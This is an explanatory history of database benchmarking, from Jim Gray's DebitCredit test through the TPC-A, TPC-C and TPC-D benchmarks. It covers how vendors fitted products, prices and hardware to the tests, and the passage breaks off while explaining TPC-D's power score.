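# Database benchmark gaming: the TPC tests, vendor optimisation and customer bake-offs

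## What do the TPC benchmarks measure, and why were they created?

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a consortium that defines standard speed tests for databases and publishes the results. Most of its members sell computers or database software. Since the council's founding in August 1988, these companies have run its tests on their own products, at their own expense, and advertised the scores. Each benchmark consists of a fixed job for a computer system and the rules for timing it. The two main parts of a TPC result are the system's speed on that job and its cost per unit of speed. Good scores helped sell products, so vendors had a strong incentive to fit their products to the tests, and some raised their scores in ways that did little for buyers.

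### Databases, transactions and queries

A database is an organised store of records that many people and programs can read and change at the same time. Most commercial databases keep their records in tables. A bank might have a table of accounts in which each row holds one account's number, owner and balance. A query is a question put to the database, such as what an account's balance is or which branches lost deposits last year. Queries are usually written in a language called SQL.

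A transaction is a group of reads and changes that must succeed or fail as a whole. If a bank's computer crashes after taking $100 from one account but before adding it to another, the database has to undo the first step. The guarantees for transactions are known by the acronym ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the data still satisfy the database's rules afterwards. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from reading each other's unfinished work, and durability means that a completed transaction survives a crash. Enforcing these guarantees takes time. For instance, the system has to write a log to disk before it confirms a transaction. A vendor who quietly relaxed one of the guarantees could therefore report a faster result.

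Online transaction processing (OLTP) consists of many small reads and updates, such as withdrawals at a bank counter. Each touches a handful of records while somebody waits for the answer. Decision support is work for analysts, in which a single query may read millions of rows and run for hours. A system can be very good at one and poor at the other, so the TPC has separate tests for them, though its first three tests did not cover decision support.

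### From a bank's request for bids to DebitCredit

In 1973 a large American bank, identified as Bank of America by Gray and Levine (2005) in *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second*, wanted to put its 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online. Its request for bids set a target of 100 transactions per second (tps), with 95% answered in under a second and the system available 99.5% of the time. The bank received two bids, one of $5 million ($50,000 per tps) from a minicomputer vendor and one of $25 million ($250,000 per tps) from a maker of large computers. It took the cheaper one, and people in the trade began to compare systems by cost per tps.

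Inside IBM, a generalised version of the bank's transaction then became TP1, the first in a series of seven transaction processing benchmarks. When IBM recoded it for a new system code-named Eagle, it also became known as ET1. This account of the names comes from a 1992 letter by Jim Gray, which DeWitt and Levine quote in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*. Gray was a database researcher who had moved from IBM to Tandem Computers and later won the Turing Award for his work on transactions.

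TP1 spread beyond IBM, and by the mid-1980s vendors were quoting TP1 figures in their sales claims. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, lists two flaws. The test ran as a batch job, with no network and no users at terminals, which inflated the numbers. It was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised it.

Gray's answer was *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985). The trade magazine Datamation printed a condensed version on 1 April of that year. According to DeWitt and Levine, Gray wrote nearly all of it but signed it "Anon et al.", partly because vendors had supplied figures on condition that he did not name their systems, and partly because he thought it was funny. He was also reacting to the Wisconsin benchmark, an academic test by DeWitt and colleagues that timed basic database operations one at a time. Gray thought this was the wrong approach.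 He wanted to time a complete business transaction, and he chose the bank's.

His test, DebitCredit, consists of one transaction repeated as fast as the system can manage:

1. The system opens a transaction and reads a 100-byte message from a teller's terminal.
2. It finds the customer's account and rewrites it with the new balance.
3. It adds a line to a history file, which holds the last 90 days of activity.
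4. It rewrites the record of the teller who handled the money.
5. It rewrites the record of the teller's branch.
6. It sends a 200-byte reply to the terminal and commits the transaction, making the changes permanent.

The test program picks the branch, teller and account at random, and in 15% of cases the account belongs to a different branch from the teller's. This simple sequence strains a database in several ways. The account table is large, so most account reads have to go to disk. The branch table is tiny and every transaction changes it, so transactions queue for the same few rows. Transactions also compete to write at the end of the history file.

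Of the five unnamed systems in the Anon paper, the fastest ran 400 tps at $40,000 per tps. The slowest, nicknamed "Funny", ran 1 tps at $400,000 per tps and needed about a million machine instructions to credit an account. Vendors took these measurements themselves. According to the paper, customers typically reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed. Gray and his contributors suspected that vendors tuned their test systems perfectly, while customers were busy just getting theirs to work.

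The paper also defined two other tests, one for sorting a million records and one for scanning a file. Vendors' marketing teams dropped both because a single tps figure was easier to promote.

### Scale, response time and price

DebitCredit came with three safeguards against flattering numbers, and the TPC later built on all of them.

The scaling rule ties the size of the test database to the speed claimed. Gray assumed that a teller sends a request every 100 seconds on average, so that the bank's 10,000 tellers produce 100 tps between them. A vendor claiming a tenth of that speed needs only a tenth of the bank, and a vendor claiming ten times the speed has to build a bank ten times as large. For every transaction per second, then, the database must hold 10 branches, 100 tellers and 100,000 accounts. With account records of 100 bytes, the figures come out like this:

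| Claimed speed | Branches | Tellers | Accounts | Account data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tps | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1 GB |
| 100 tps | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 GB |
| 1,000 tps | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 10 GB |
| 8,300 tps | 83,000 | 830,000 | 830 million | 83 GB |

The rule matters because a computer reads from memory far faster than from disk. Typical machines in 1985 had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory, which was enough for the branch and teller tables but far too little for the account table. Without the rule, a vendor could shrink the account table until it fitted into memory and then report a speed that no real bank would get.

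Gray himself gave the best illustration in 2005, when he and Charles Levine, both by then at Microsoft, ran the DebitCredit database transaction on a laptop worth about $2,000. They measured an average of 8,346 tps, about eighty times the 1973 target. Their report follows the measurements with a section headed "Why these tps results are bogus". The laptop held 10 million accounts, the number the rule requires for a claim of 100 tps. A claim of 8,300 tps requires 830 million, and Gray and Levine estimated that a database of that size would need 420 GB of disk and at least 80 GB of memory. The laptop had 74 GB of disk and 1 GB of memory. They had also cut the account records to about 25 bytes, so that all 10 million fitted into about 250 MB, and once the program had warmed up it never read the database from disk again. The measured rate was accurate, but the database was sized for a much smaller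 bank than that rate implied.

The second safeguard is the limit on response time. A computer does the most work per second when requests are piling up, but that is also when users wait longest. Under Gray's definition, a vendor could quote only a rate at which 95% of transactions were answered within one second. The clock started when the last bit of the request arrived at the machine and stopped when the first bit of the reply left.

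A percentage limit still allows long stalls. Gray and Levine's laptop stalled for 20 to 30 seconds at a time while the database copied its changes to disk. They estimated that in a properly scaled run, such a stall would push about 250,000 transactions past the two-second mark that the TPC later adopted, which is less than 4% of the 7 million in a 15-minute test. If the knock-on delays stayed small, the system would pass even though every teller's screen had frozen for half a minute.

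Price was the third safeguard. A vendor had to publish the five-year cost of buying, installing and maintaining the hardware and software in the machine room, and divide it by the system's speed. This stopped vendors from winning with a huge machine while hiding its price. The figure deliberately left out terminals, staff and application development, and the Anon paper estimates that it covered only about a fifth of the real cost of owning such a system. Gray accepted this because the sum was easy to check by counting the boxes and software packages and looking up each one in the price book.

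### The claims of 1985 to 1988

No one was responsible for enforcing these safeguards. Vendors eagerly adopted DebitCredit but, according to Shanley, often left out the requirements that slowed them down. Some continued to quote TP1 results, and others ran their own interpretation of either test.

When Oracle launched version 6 of its database in July 1988, for example, it claimed 265 tps on an IBM mainframe, against a record of 241 for Tandem, and explained to the press how others manipulated TP1. Tech Monitor (1988) reported Oracle's list, which included the size of the database, the programming language, the number of processors, and the way of measuring the share of transactions that finish within a second. Oracle said that it had used a fully scaled database of 5 million rows. By Gray's rule, that is the right size for 50 tps, which fits the 49 tps that Oracle reported on a DEC machine.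 The mainframe figure would have required 26.5 million accounts.

IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) meanwhile disagreed about the speed of the same computer. DEC published externally audited DebitCredit tests that put one IBM model at 5.0 tps. IBM hired its own consultant, who got 17.1. DEC objected that IBM had simulated only 10 terminals for each tps, while DEC had used 100. IBM reran the test DEC's way, and Tech Monitor reported that the score fell only to 15.8. The number of terminals therefore explained about a tenth of the gap. Outsiders could not explain the rest because DEC had not yet published the details of its own runs.

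Vendors were still quarrelling over database size in about 1990. The computer maker Pyramid Technology advertised a score on an Oracle banking test, and Oracle, whose software Pyramid was running, complained that the account table was only 10 megabytes and sat entirely in memory. Tech Monitor quotes Oracle's James Sha as saying that proper scaling would have needed at least 2 gigabytes. If each record had DebitCredit's usual 100 bytes, Pyramid's table was big enough to support a claim of only one transaction per second. Sha also said that Pyramid had priced only the hardware.

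### The founding of the TPC

By 1988 this had frustrated Omri Serlin, an industry consultant and newsletter publisher. He drafted a stricter version of DebitCredit with Tom Sawyer of the Codd and Date Consulting Group, and on 10 August he persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. (A press report from the time names only seven: Control Data, DEC, Pyramid, Stratus, Sybase, Tandem and Wang.) That report, also in Tech Monitor, cites further frustration with RAMP-C, a private IBM benchmark whose detailed specification IBM would not publish. IBM still joined, and within about a year the council had 27 members.

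The TPC was a vendors' organisation from the start. A membership list in one of its specifications (TPC, 1994) has 47 names, nearly all of them makers of hardware or software. The few exceptions include the Australian Government and the accountants KPMG Peat Marwick. There was also a practical reason to leave the testing to vendors. After the Wisconsin benchmark embarrassed several of them, every major database vendor except IBM had added a "DeWitt clause" to its licences. These clauses forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission, so results would have to come from the vendors.

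The council published its first test, TPC-A, an amended version of DebitCredit, in November 1989. It loosened the response limit to 90% of transactions within two seconds. Vendors had to simulate 10 terminals for each tps and include them in the price. Gray, who represented Tandem in the council's first year, wrote the clause on the ACID guarantees, and vendors now had to show by specific tests that their systems provided them.

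TPC-A also required every vendor to publish a full disclosure report with enough detail for a competitor to check the result. Gray had tried the idea at Tandem in 1987, when the company ran DebitCredit at 208 tps and had outsiders, Codd and Date, audit the run. Tandem Computers' *NonStop SQL Benchmark Workbook* (1987) contains the programs, the database definitions, the script for the simulated terminals and a letter from the auditors.

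TPC reports follow the same pattern, beginning with the main result. In April 1992, Digital Equipment Corporation's *TPC Benchmark B Full Disclosure Report for the DECsystem 5000 Model 25* gave a five-year cost of $65,096 and a speed of 23.8 tps for a small DEC workstation, or $2,735 per tps. A report also names the hardware and software tested, such as Silicon Graphics' CHALLENGE XL server and Oracle's ORACLE7 database (Silicon Graphics, 1993). Most of a report consists of details that a suspicious rival would want to check. In a TPC-A report, Silicon Graphics (1994) included the test program's source code, the commands that set up the database, the tuning settings, the storage calculations and a letter attesting to the result. Such letters were optional until the TPC made independent audits compulsory in 1993.

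### The family of tests

TPC-A and TPC-B both use a bank transaction as their workload. TPC-B leaves out the terminals and the network, much as TP1 had done, and the TPC describes it as a database stress test. TPC-C replaced the bank with a wholesale supplier and the single transaction with a mix of five. The council introduced TPC-D for decision support, and in 1999 its members voted to replace it with two tests: TPC-H for queries that aren't known in advance and TPC-R for routine reports. TPC-DS, a retail test, followed in 2012. That year, The Register's *New standard test of Big Data bang per system buck rolls out* described its mix of single-user queries, many-user queries and data loading.

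The council never presented a score as a forecast of the performance a buyer would get. In its summary of TPC-A, it warns against using the test in place of trials with the customer's own application, which the industry calls bake-offs.

The table's last column follows the TPC's list of specifications as of 27 July 2026. The TPC's page gives 1995 as the year TPC-D was approved, while Shanley's history gives 1994.

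| Test | Year | Imitated business | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-A | 1989 | Bank tellers at terminals | Transactions per second (tpsA) | Obsolete since 1995 |
| TPC-B | 1990 | The same bank, without terminals or network | Transactions per second (tpsB) | Obsolete since 1995 |
| TPC-C | 1992 | Wholesale supplier taking orders | New orders per minute (tpmC) | Active |
| TPC-D | 1995 | Analysts running long, complex queries | Query throughput (QthD) | Obsolete since 1999 |
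| TPC-H | 1999 | Analysts with unforeseen questions | Queries per hour (QphH) | Active |
| TPC-R | 1999 | Routine business reports | Queries per hour (QphR) | Obsolete since 2005 |
| TPC-E | 2007 | Brokerage firm handling trades | Trade results per second (tpsE) | Active |
| TPC-DS | 2012 | Retailer analysing its business | Queries per hour (QphDS) | Active |

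## How did vendors fit their systems to the transaction benchmarks?

Because TPC-A and TPC-B repeat a single short transaction, making that transaction more efficient raised a vendor's whole score. In June 1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, together with TPC-A and TPC-B results far above its old ones. On DEC's VAX 6000-560 computer, its TPC-B score rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second. A new feature called the discrete transaction accounted for part of the improvement. That August, Charles Levine, who worked for Oracle's rival Tandem, brought the feature to wider attention in a post to several online discussion groups (Levine 1992, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*).

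### How discrete transactions worked

An ordinary Oracle transaction changes data in memory as it runs and stores two kinds of information about each change. Redo information describes the new state, so that the database can repeat the change after a crash. Undo information preserves the old state, so that the database can cancel a failed transaction and give long queries a consistent view of the data. If a teller changes an account while a long report is running, Oracle rebuilds the account's earlier value for the report from the undo information, and neither the report nor the teller has to wait. Oracle sold this ability to mix long queries with updates as one of its main advantages.

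A discrete transaction leaves the data alone until the very end. Oracle's manual, which Levine quotes at length, gives this sequence:

1. The program announces a discrete transaction before its first statement.
2. As the program makes its changes, the database notes them as redo information in a separate area of memory. It does not touch the data blocks, the units in which it stores rows.
3. When the program commits, the database writes the redo information to the log on disk, along with that of other transactions committing at the same moment.
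4. The database applies the changes to the blocks and hands control back to the program.

Since no block changes before the commit, the database doesn't need to write undo information. This saves work but imposes several restrictions. A discrete transaction can change each block only once and can't span several databases. It also can't see its own changes, so it can't add a new department and then an employee in that department, because the check that the department exists would fail. And if a long query needs the old version of a row that a discrete transaction has since changed, the query stops with the error "snapshot too old".

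These restrictions cause only one problem for TPC-A. The bank transaction writes one row in each of four tables, so the rows are normally in four different blocks. It uses only one database, and no long query runs at the same time. The problem was that the program has to report the customer's new balance, which a discrete transaction cannot read back. Oracle solved this by using a trigger, a small procedure that the database runs automatically when a row changes, to retrieve the balance.

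It isn't clear how much of the jump from 153 to 315 tps came from the option. Oracle had also changed how the test program looked up accounts, and Levine assumed that version 7 contained other internal improvements.

### Could anyone else use them?

Levine doubted it, because to be sure that a transaction would not change the same block twice, a programmer had to know how the rows were physically arranged on disk, which a database is supposed to hide. Berenson (1993), who worked on DEC's competing database Rdb, thought that the option severely limited the SQL a transaction could contain and disrupted Oracle's normal way of keeping simultaneous users from interfering with one another, so an application with queries much more complex than TPC-A's was unlikely to benefit. He objected less to the technique itself than to how "un-Oracle-like" it was. In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*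 (2007), Berenson recalled that he and his colleagues had been unable to think of any real application for it.

Both men worked for competitors. Richard Finkelstein, an independent analyst, came to the same view in a message of March 1994 that Green (1994), a product manager at Informix, quotes in a reply. Finkelstein had never met anyone who used the option. (He also wrote that discrete transactions did no logging, which is wrong, since the redo information still goes to the log.)

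The best defence came from Torbjornsen (1993), a Norwegian academic who had no connection with Oracle and had never used its software. He understood the option to resemble the "field calls" that IBM added to its IMS database in 1976, nine years before the DebitCredit paper. IBM could not have had the benchmark in mind, so somebody must have needed the feature. Banks, airlines and telephone companies do run huge numbers of very light transactions, and TPC-A was meant for them. This is good reason to believe the technique had real uses, but it doesn't fully meet Berenson's objection that Oracle's own customers had bought a different kind of database and would have had to give up much of it.

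Oracle kept the feature after the dispute ended. Its 1997 tuning manual for version 8 still describes it, using a library checkout program as an example. By then a discrete transaction could lock a row and read its old value before changing it. The sample program tries a discrete transaction first and, if that fails, repeats the work as an ordinary one. The option was off by default, and according to O'Reilly's *DISCRETE_TRANSACTIONS_ENABLED*, the setting became obsolete with the next version, Oracle8i. The documented example is some evidence that the feature was generally useful, but nobody on either side of the dispute named a customer who had used it in production.

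### The Standish dispute

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a small consulting firm in Massachusetts, publicised the matter in a report called *The Foul Flag Flies for Oracle*. Standish accused Oracle of building the option solely to run TPC-A as efficiently as possible. According to Tech Monitor, it argued that discrete transactions kept just enough of Oracle's integrity features to pass the test, and that "very few, if any" developers could use what remained. The accusation also concerned IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC, which had all published scores for their own computers running Oracle7 with the option. DEC's hardware had therefore benefited from a feature that its own database engineers were denouncing.

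Standish said that Oracle had violated the spirit of the TPC. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention a spirit or benchmark specials. It also accused Standish of defamation, trade libel and interference with its business. Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem was financing Standish, and noted that both wanted the council to review its policies. The rumour, if true, would explain the timing of Standish's attack but would not show whether the attack was fair.

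Oracle was right about the letter of the rules. Berenson, who had good reason to say otherwise, wrote that several parties had searched the results for a violation and that the one formal challenge had failed. He also saw why a ban on specials would be hard to apply. Rdb had tuning features useful only for heavy update work, and he did not regard those as specials. It was also unclear whether a vendor could prove a feature was genuine with one customer's testimony or would need ten.

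DEC pushed hard for a ban on benchmark specials, and the TPC adopted one in September 1993. When the ban took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994, Oracle chose not to test its discrete transactions option against it, and by October 1994 it had withdrawn all its results. The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special and, according to its historian, Shanley, never formally discussed the question.

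Meanwhile, Oracle kept advertising the scores. In August, Finkelstein (1993) complained about an advertisement that claimed 1,000 tps and 10,000 simultaneous users on two low-end Unix machines. The number of users comes from TPC-A's ratio of ten terminals per tps. He said that, in his experience, Oracle would struggle to reach a hundredth of such rates in production, but he offered no measurements.

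### How TPC-C limits the score

Berenson concluded in 1993 that vendors had "cracked" TPC-A and TPC-B, tuning their systems so closely to these tests that the scores no longer separated good products from bad or predicted what customers would get. He wanted the industry to move to TPC-C, whose results Green also thought were sound.

The wholesale supplier in TPC-C has many regional warehouses. In the version now in force, the TPC (2010) defines nine tables and five types of transaction. Simulated users at terminals choose among the five at random. They spend a fixed time typing and a variable time thinking:

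| Transaction | What the user does | Share of the mix | Typing time | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-Order | Enters an order for 5 to 15 items | No minimum; at most 45% | 18 s | 12 s |
| Payment | Records a customer's payment | At least 43% | 3 s | 12 s |
| Order-Status | Looks up a customer's last order | At least 4% | 2 s | 10 s |
| Delivery | Processes waiting orders for delivery | At least 4% | 2 s | 5 s |
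| Stock-Level | Checks for items running low | At least 4% | 2 s | 5 s |

Only New-Order transactions count towards the score, though the system must also run the other four types. At least 90% of each type must finish within 5 seconds, except for Stock-Level, where the limit is 20 seconds.

The warehouse is the unit of scaling. Each one comes with 10 sales districts, 30,000 customers, 100,000 stock records and 10 terminals, and takes up about 69 megabytes before the test starts. Because the users have to type and think, ten terminals can produce only so many orders, however fast the computer is. With the permitted maximum of 45% New-Orders, the average time for one cycle at a terminal is

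0.45 × 30 + 0.43 × 15 + 0.04 × 12 + 0.04 × 7 + 0.04 × 7 = 20.99 seconds.

If the computer answers instantly, ten terminals complete about 28.6 transactions a minute, of which 12.86 are new orders. That 12.86 is the ceiling in the specification. The specification also sets a floor of 9 tpmC per warehouse, which stops vendors from configuring far more data than the test uses.

A vendor claiming a million tpmC therefore needs at least 1,000,000 ÷ 12.86, or 77,761 warehouses, and may have at most 111,111. The minimum requires about 778,000 simulated terminals, 2.3 billion customers and 5.3 terabytes of initial data. Gray and Levine's trick of running a small database very fast on a laptop would not work here, because the waiting times would limit the score.

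### Why the work divides so easily

TPC-C's design makes it easy to spread over many machines. Each terminal belongs to one warehouse for the whole test, and nearly all its work concerns that warehouse. Only 1% of order lines require an item from another warehouse, so about nine in ten orders can be filled entirely from the terminal's own warehouse. In 15% of payments, the customer belongs to a different warehouse. Order-Status, Delivery and Stock-Level transactions use only the terminal's own warehouse. Altogether, about 11% of transactions involve a second warehouse.

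In TPC-C, an average order takes about 35 operations on individual rows, of which only 0.1 involve another warehouse's stock. The warehouses share only one table, the list of items for sale. It has 100,000 rows regardless of the system's size, and since the test never changes it, every machine can have its own copy.

A vendor can therefore put one group of warehouses on each machine and add machines as needed. The share of transactions that cross from one machine to another never exceeds 11%, however many machines there are. In a business where each item on an order could come from any warehouse, a ten-item order would involve nine or ten machines if the data were spread over 100, and all of them would have to agree before the order could commit.

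All of this was deliberate. The specification describes the design as one that "can be distributed without structural changes to transactions", and it expressly allows vendors to divide tables by rows. Vendors must disclose how they did it, and an ordinary program must still be able to use each divided table as if it were whole.

### The clustered records of 2000

At the launch of Windows 2000 in February 2000, Bill Gates announced a TPC-C record of 227,079 tpmC. Microsoft and Compaq reached it with a pre-release version of SQL Server 2000 on 12 servers of eight processors each. Oracle's best clustered result was 135,461 tpmC on four large Sun machines, which also had 96 processors in total. Microsoft's system relied on a new feature, distributed partitioned views, in which each server controls its own slice of a table while programs see the table as a whole. Enterprise Systems Journal's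 *Microsoft Boasts Its SQL Server 2000 Benchmarks* (2000) pointed out that the system was not a cluster in the traditional sense.

The record stood for less than five months. After a challenge from a party the TPC would not name, the council found on 29 June that the record broke the rule on using divided tables as if they were whole. The problem was the primary key, the value that identifies a row, such as an employee number. In Microsoft's arrangement the key also determined which server held the row, so changing a key could mean moving the row to another machine. The pre-release software did not allow this.

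TPC-C transactions never change a primary key, and a Microsoft manager quoted in Computerworld's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* (2000) said the missing function had made no material difference to the score. The reruns support this. With the function added and processors of the same speed, the 12-server system reached 229,913 tpmC, slightly more than before, although Microsoft may have tuned other things in the meantime. Jonathan Eunice, an analyst quoted by Computerworld, estimated that repeating the tests could easily cost $1 million.

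Microsoft (2000) also protested that other vendors' clustered databases had lacked the function without anyone objecting. An item on Oracle FAQ (2000) supports this, naming earlier clustered results from Oracle and Tandem. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000) reports that ten more results, some as old as 1996, were no longer on the list within a month of the ruling. Those tests used Oracle and Sybase databases. The council's reading of the rule surprised IBM, which had to add the function to its DB2 database before it could submit a clustered result.

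IBM's result came out in the first week of July and nearly doubled the disqualified record. Bekker (2000), in *Wintel Benchmark on IBM Servers Shatters TPC-C Record*, gives it as 440,879 tpmC on 32 servers, each with four processors. The best score for a single machine at the time was 135,815. Dividing the clustered scores by the number of servers shows how little the machines got in each other's way:

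| Clustered system | Database servers | tpmC | tpmC per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Compaq, February 2000 (disqualified) | 8 | 152,207 | 19,026 |
| Microsoft and Compaq, February 2000 (disqualified) | 12 | 227,079 | 18,923 |
| Microsoft and Compaq, July 2000, 550 MHz | 8 | 161,719 | 20,215 |
| Microsoft and Compaq, July 2000, 550 MHz | 12 | 229,913 | 19,159 |
| Microsoft and Compaq, July 2000, 700 MHz | 8 | 179,658 | 22,457 |
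| Microsoft and Compaq, July 2000, 700 MHz | 12 | 262,243 | 21,854 |
| IBM, July 2000 | 32 | 440,879 | 13,777 |

In each pair of otherwise similar Microsoft systems, going from 8 servers to 12 cost between 1% and 5% of the speed per server. (IBM's figure is lower partly because its servers had half as many processors.)

### The current record

Vendors have taken the same method much further in the quarter of a century since. In March 2023 Tencent submitted a score of 814,854,791 tpmC on 1,650 nodes, according to the TPC's list of recent results. Alibaba Cloud's PolarDB system more than doubled that in January 2025, with 2,055,076,649 tpmC, and was still first in the TPC's ranking of 23 September 2026 (TPC, 2026).

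Alibaba Cloud's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2025) describes 2,340 data nodes, each with 48 virtual processors, 512 gigabytes of memory and 31.5 terabytes of storage. The database held 163,215,000 warehouses, and the system reached 12.59 tpmC per warehouse, 98% of the theoretical maximum. Alibaba Cloud split eight of the nine tables by warehouse number and copied the ninth, the list of items, to every node. To find a row, the software divides the warehouse number by 58,500, and the remainder identifies one of 58,500 partitions. A second division, by 2,340, gives the node.

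Alibaba Cloud also stayed close to the limits of the workload. Remote items made up 0.952% of order lines, where the rules allow 0.95% to 1.05%, and payments made up 43.046% of transactions, against a minimum of 43%. Staying this close to the limits gains very little by itself. The scaling rule affects the test's realism much more, because at this speed it requires 4.9 trillion customers, or roughly 600 for every person on Earth.

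Few vendors still compete. The September 2026 ranking has only five active results, and the second-placed system scored 279,185 tpmC, well below the score IBM published in July 2000.

### Is splitting the data a trick?

There is a good case that dividing the data to keep most transactions on one machine isn't gaming the benchmark. Companies with a lot of data commonly divide it by region, branch or customer for the same reason. A wholesaler whose customers mostly buy from the nearest warehouse has a strong reason to do so. The databases must also correctly handle transactions that span two nodes. Alibaba Cloud's software uses a protocol in which both nodes commit or both abort, and the TPC requires tests of this. Alibaba Cloud's engineers also shut down a physical server running two data nodes while the system was under full load. Standby copies took over, and the system returned to a steady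 rate within several minutes.

SQL Server's partitioned views helped Microsoft catch up with Oracle and IBM on speed, but Directions on Microsoft (2000) warned that the views took painstaking work to exploit. Eunice thought clustered scores were less important than single-machine scores, because customers would rather look after one big server than sixteen small ones.

Dividing data is therefore different from using discrete transactions, for which critics could find no users. But TPC-C leaves out the difficulty of finding a good way to divide the data. Every table that grows in the test includes a warehouse number, and all five transactions follow the warehouse boundaries. A company whose data divides as neatly can expect its system to scale in much the same way. If a company's data on customers, products and suppliers is all interlinked, a score from 2,340 nodes is little help in predicting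 how much performance a second node would add.

### Prices and hardware

Vendors worked on the cost per transaction too. Prickett Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, considered some of the pricing worse than anything vendors did to the speed. Vendors who had to price the users' terminals in the early tests were soon offering special ones that were surprisingly cheap. (Terminals have since dropped out of the calculation. Alibaba Cloud simulated 1.6 billion of them, and the only user equipment on its price list is three laptops, two of them spares.)

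Discounts made a bigger difference. By 2004 vendors were taking 40% to 50% off for "large systems", discounts that according to Prickett Morgan ordinary customers could get only in the most competitive situations. The TPC does not allow individually negotiated discounts, but a vendor may apply any discount in its standard policy. In 2004 the members agreed to show the discount on each component and to use the price of a single purchase, but large discounts continued. In 2025 Alibaba Cloud took 50% off its nodes and storage, cutting the three-year cost from 3.2 billion yuan to 1.6 billion, or 0.80 yuan per tpmC. That discount may well be open to any buyer on the same terms, but few customers will ever order 2,340 nodes.

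Vendors could also lower their reported costs through licence terms. IT Market Strategy's *Additional Caveats Obscure Oracle’s TPC Benchmark* (2009) relays a complaint from Conor O'Mahony, a product manager at IBM, about a TPC-C result that Oracle had just published. Oracle had priced a licence that expired after three years, while IBM's figures included a permanent licence, upgrades and round-the-clock support. TPC-C counts costs over exactly three years, so the buyer's next licence payment would fall just outside the calculation. O'Mahony worked for a competitor and was not neutral, but the difference in terms is documented.

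Vendors could also publish scores for systems that nobody could buy yet. Sun (1999) noted in its 24 March price sheet for the Starfire server that the Oracle software would be available on 18 May and another component on 31 July. IBM announced its July 2000 record for a system due on 7 December, so for five months it could compare a future product with what its rivals were already selling. The TPC requires anyone who quotes a TPC-C score in public to include the availability date. Alibaba Cloud, however, set its record with a system that was already on sale when the company submitted its result.

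Some of the hardware made sense only for the test. TPC-C requires vendors to scale the database with the system's performance, which stops them from testing on tiny databases, and to price enough disk space for 60 days of new orders. These requirements seemed reasonable in 1992, but as processors became faster, a powerful server needed tens of terabytes of disk to qualify, far more than a customer would normally attach to it. By 2004, disks accounted for about half the cost of a typical test system.

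In *TPC-C Result Proves DB2 is “Better” Than Oracle*, Closson (2006) called the result an arms race. He had worked on Oracle's TPC-C tests in the 1990s, and he thought anyone with enough floor space, power, cooling and cables could get a huge score. He also hinted that vendors did not always install the same software they shipped to customers, because the auditors did not check the installation, but he gave no example.

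## Why did precomputed answers end the TPC-D benchmark?

Vendors knew in advance which questions were in TPC-D, the TPC's first decision support test. Answering them only required reading data, so a vendor could prepare the answers before the timed run. A database can't do this for a bank transaction, which changes data. Between April 1998 and February 1999, Oracle's time for one TPC-D question fell from 22 minutes to 0.7 seconds on the same model of Sun computer. By May 1999, the TPC had abolished the test.

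### Seventeen questions and two scores

TPC-D simulated the work of analysts at an international distributor. It had 17 queries and two update functions, one that added new sales and one that removed old ones. The smallest permitted database held 1 gigabyte, with 10,000 suppliers and almost ten million rows, but the results that vendors advertised most heavily used 1,000 gigabytes. The queries were meant to represent ad hoc questions, which an analyst thinks up on the spot.

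Query 5 became the most famous of them. For one region and one year, it lists each nation's revenue from sales in which the customer and supplier were in the same nation. A distributor might use the answer to decide whether to open local warehouses. The database has to combine six tables to compute the answer from scratch, including the enormous one that lists every item on every order.

Vendors reported two speeds. The throughput score is the number of queries completed per hour, multiplied by the size of the database in gigabytes. It normally comes from a test with several simulated users, though a vendor could base it on the single-user run. The power score describes how fast the system serves one user, who runs the 17 queries and two updates one after another:

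power = 3,600 × database size in gigabytes ÷ geometric mean of the 19 times in seconds

The geometric mean of 19 numbers is the 19th root of their product. TPC (1998), a draft of the test's second version, gives the same formula with 24 timed items because that version had 22 queries.

### How a materialised view works

A materialised view is a stored query result that the database keeps up to date and can use in place of the original tables. Suppose that a chain of 1,000 shops has a billion sales records, and that its managers often want the total for each shop:

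`SELECT shop, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY shop`

Without any preparation, the database reads a billion records every time somebody asks. With a materialised view, it works like this:

1. The database administrator defines a view containing the total for each shop and permits the database to use it for other people's queries.
2. The database reads the billion records once, adds them up and stores the 1,000 totals on disk.
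3. A manager later submits the query above, which mentions only the sales table.
4. The optimiser, the part of the database that decides how to carry out a query, recognises that the stored totals contain the answer. It rewrites the query to read those 1,000 rows, and the manager notices only that the answer came back quickly.
5. As new sales arrive, the stored totals go out of date and the database has to refresh them.

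According to the Oracle 8i tuning manual, the database can refresh a view by recomputing it completely or, for some kinds of view, by applying only the changes since the last refresh. It can do this as part of each transaction that changes the data, which adds work to the transaction, or later on request, which leaves the totals stale until then. The view also takes up disk space, and building it from a large table can take a long time.

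One view can serve several queries. The manual suggests that five or six well-written views might be enough for twenty common queries. But if a manager asks for sales by hour of the day, the 1,000 totals are useless because they aren't broken down by hour.

TPC-D varied its questions a little. In Query 5, for example, the region and the date changed from run to run. A materialised view of domestic revenue by nation and year could still answer every version of the question. Even with every country in the world and ten years of sales, the view would have only about 2,000 rows.

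### What one fast query did to the score

A geometric mean rewards proportional improvements equally, however long the item took to begin with. Cutting a query from 1,000 seconds to 10 raises the power score exactly as much as cutting another from 1 second to a hundredth of a second. This stops one very long query from deciding the result, but it also makes a spectacular gain on a few queries extremely valuable. If all 19 items take 100 seconds at first, and stored answers cut some of them to 1 second, the score changes as follows:

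| Items cut to 1 second | Total time | Geometric mean | Power score, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 s | 100 s | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,801 s | 78.5 s | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1,405 s | 29.8 s | 3.4 |
| 10 | 910 s | 8.9 s | 11.3 |

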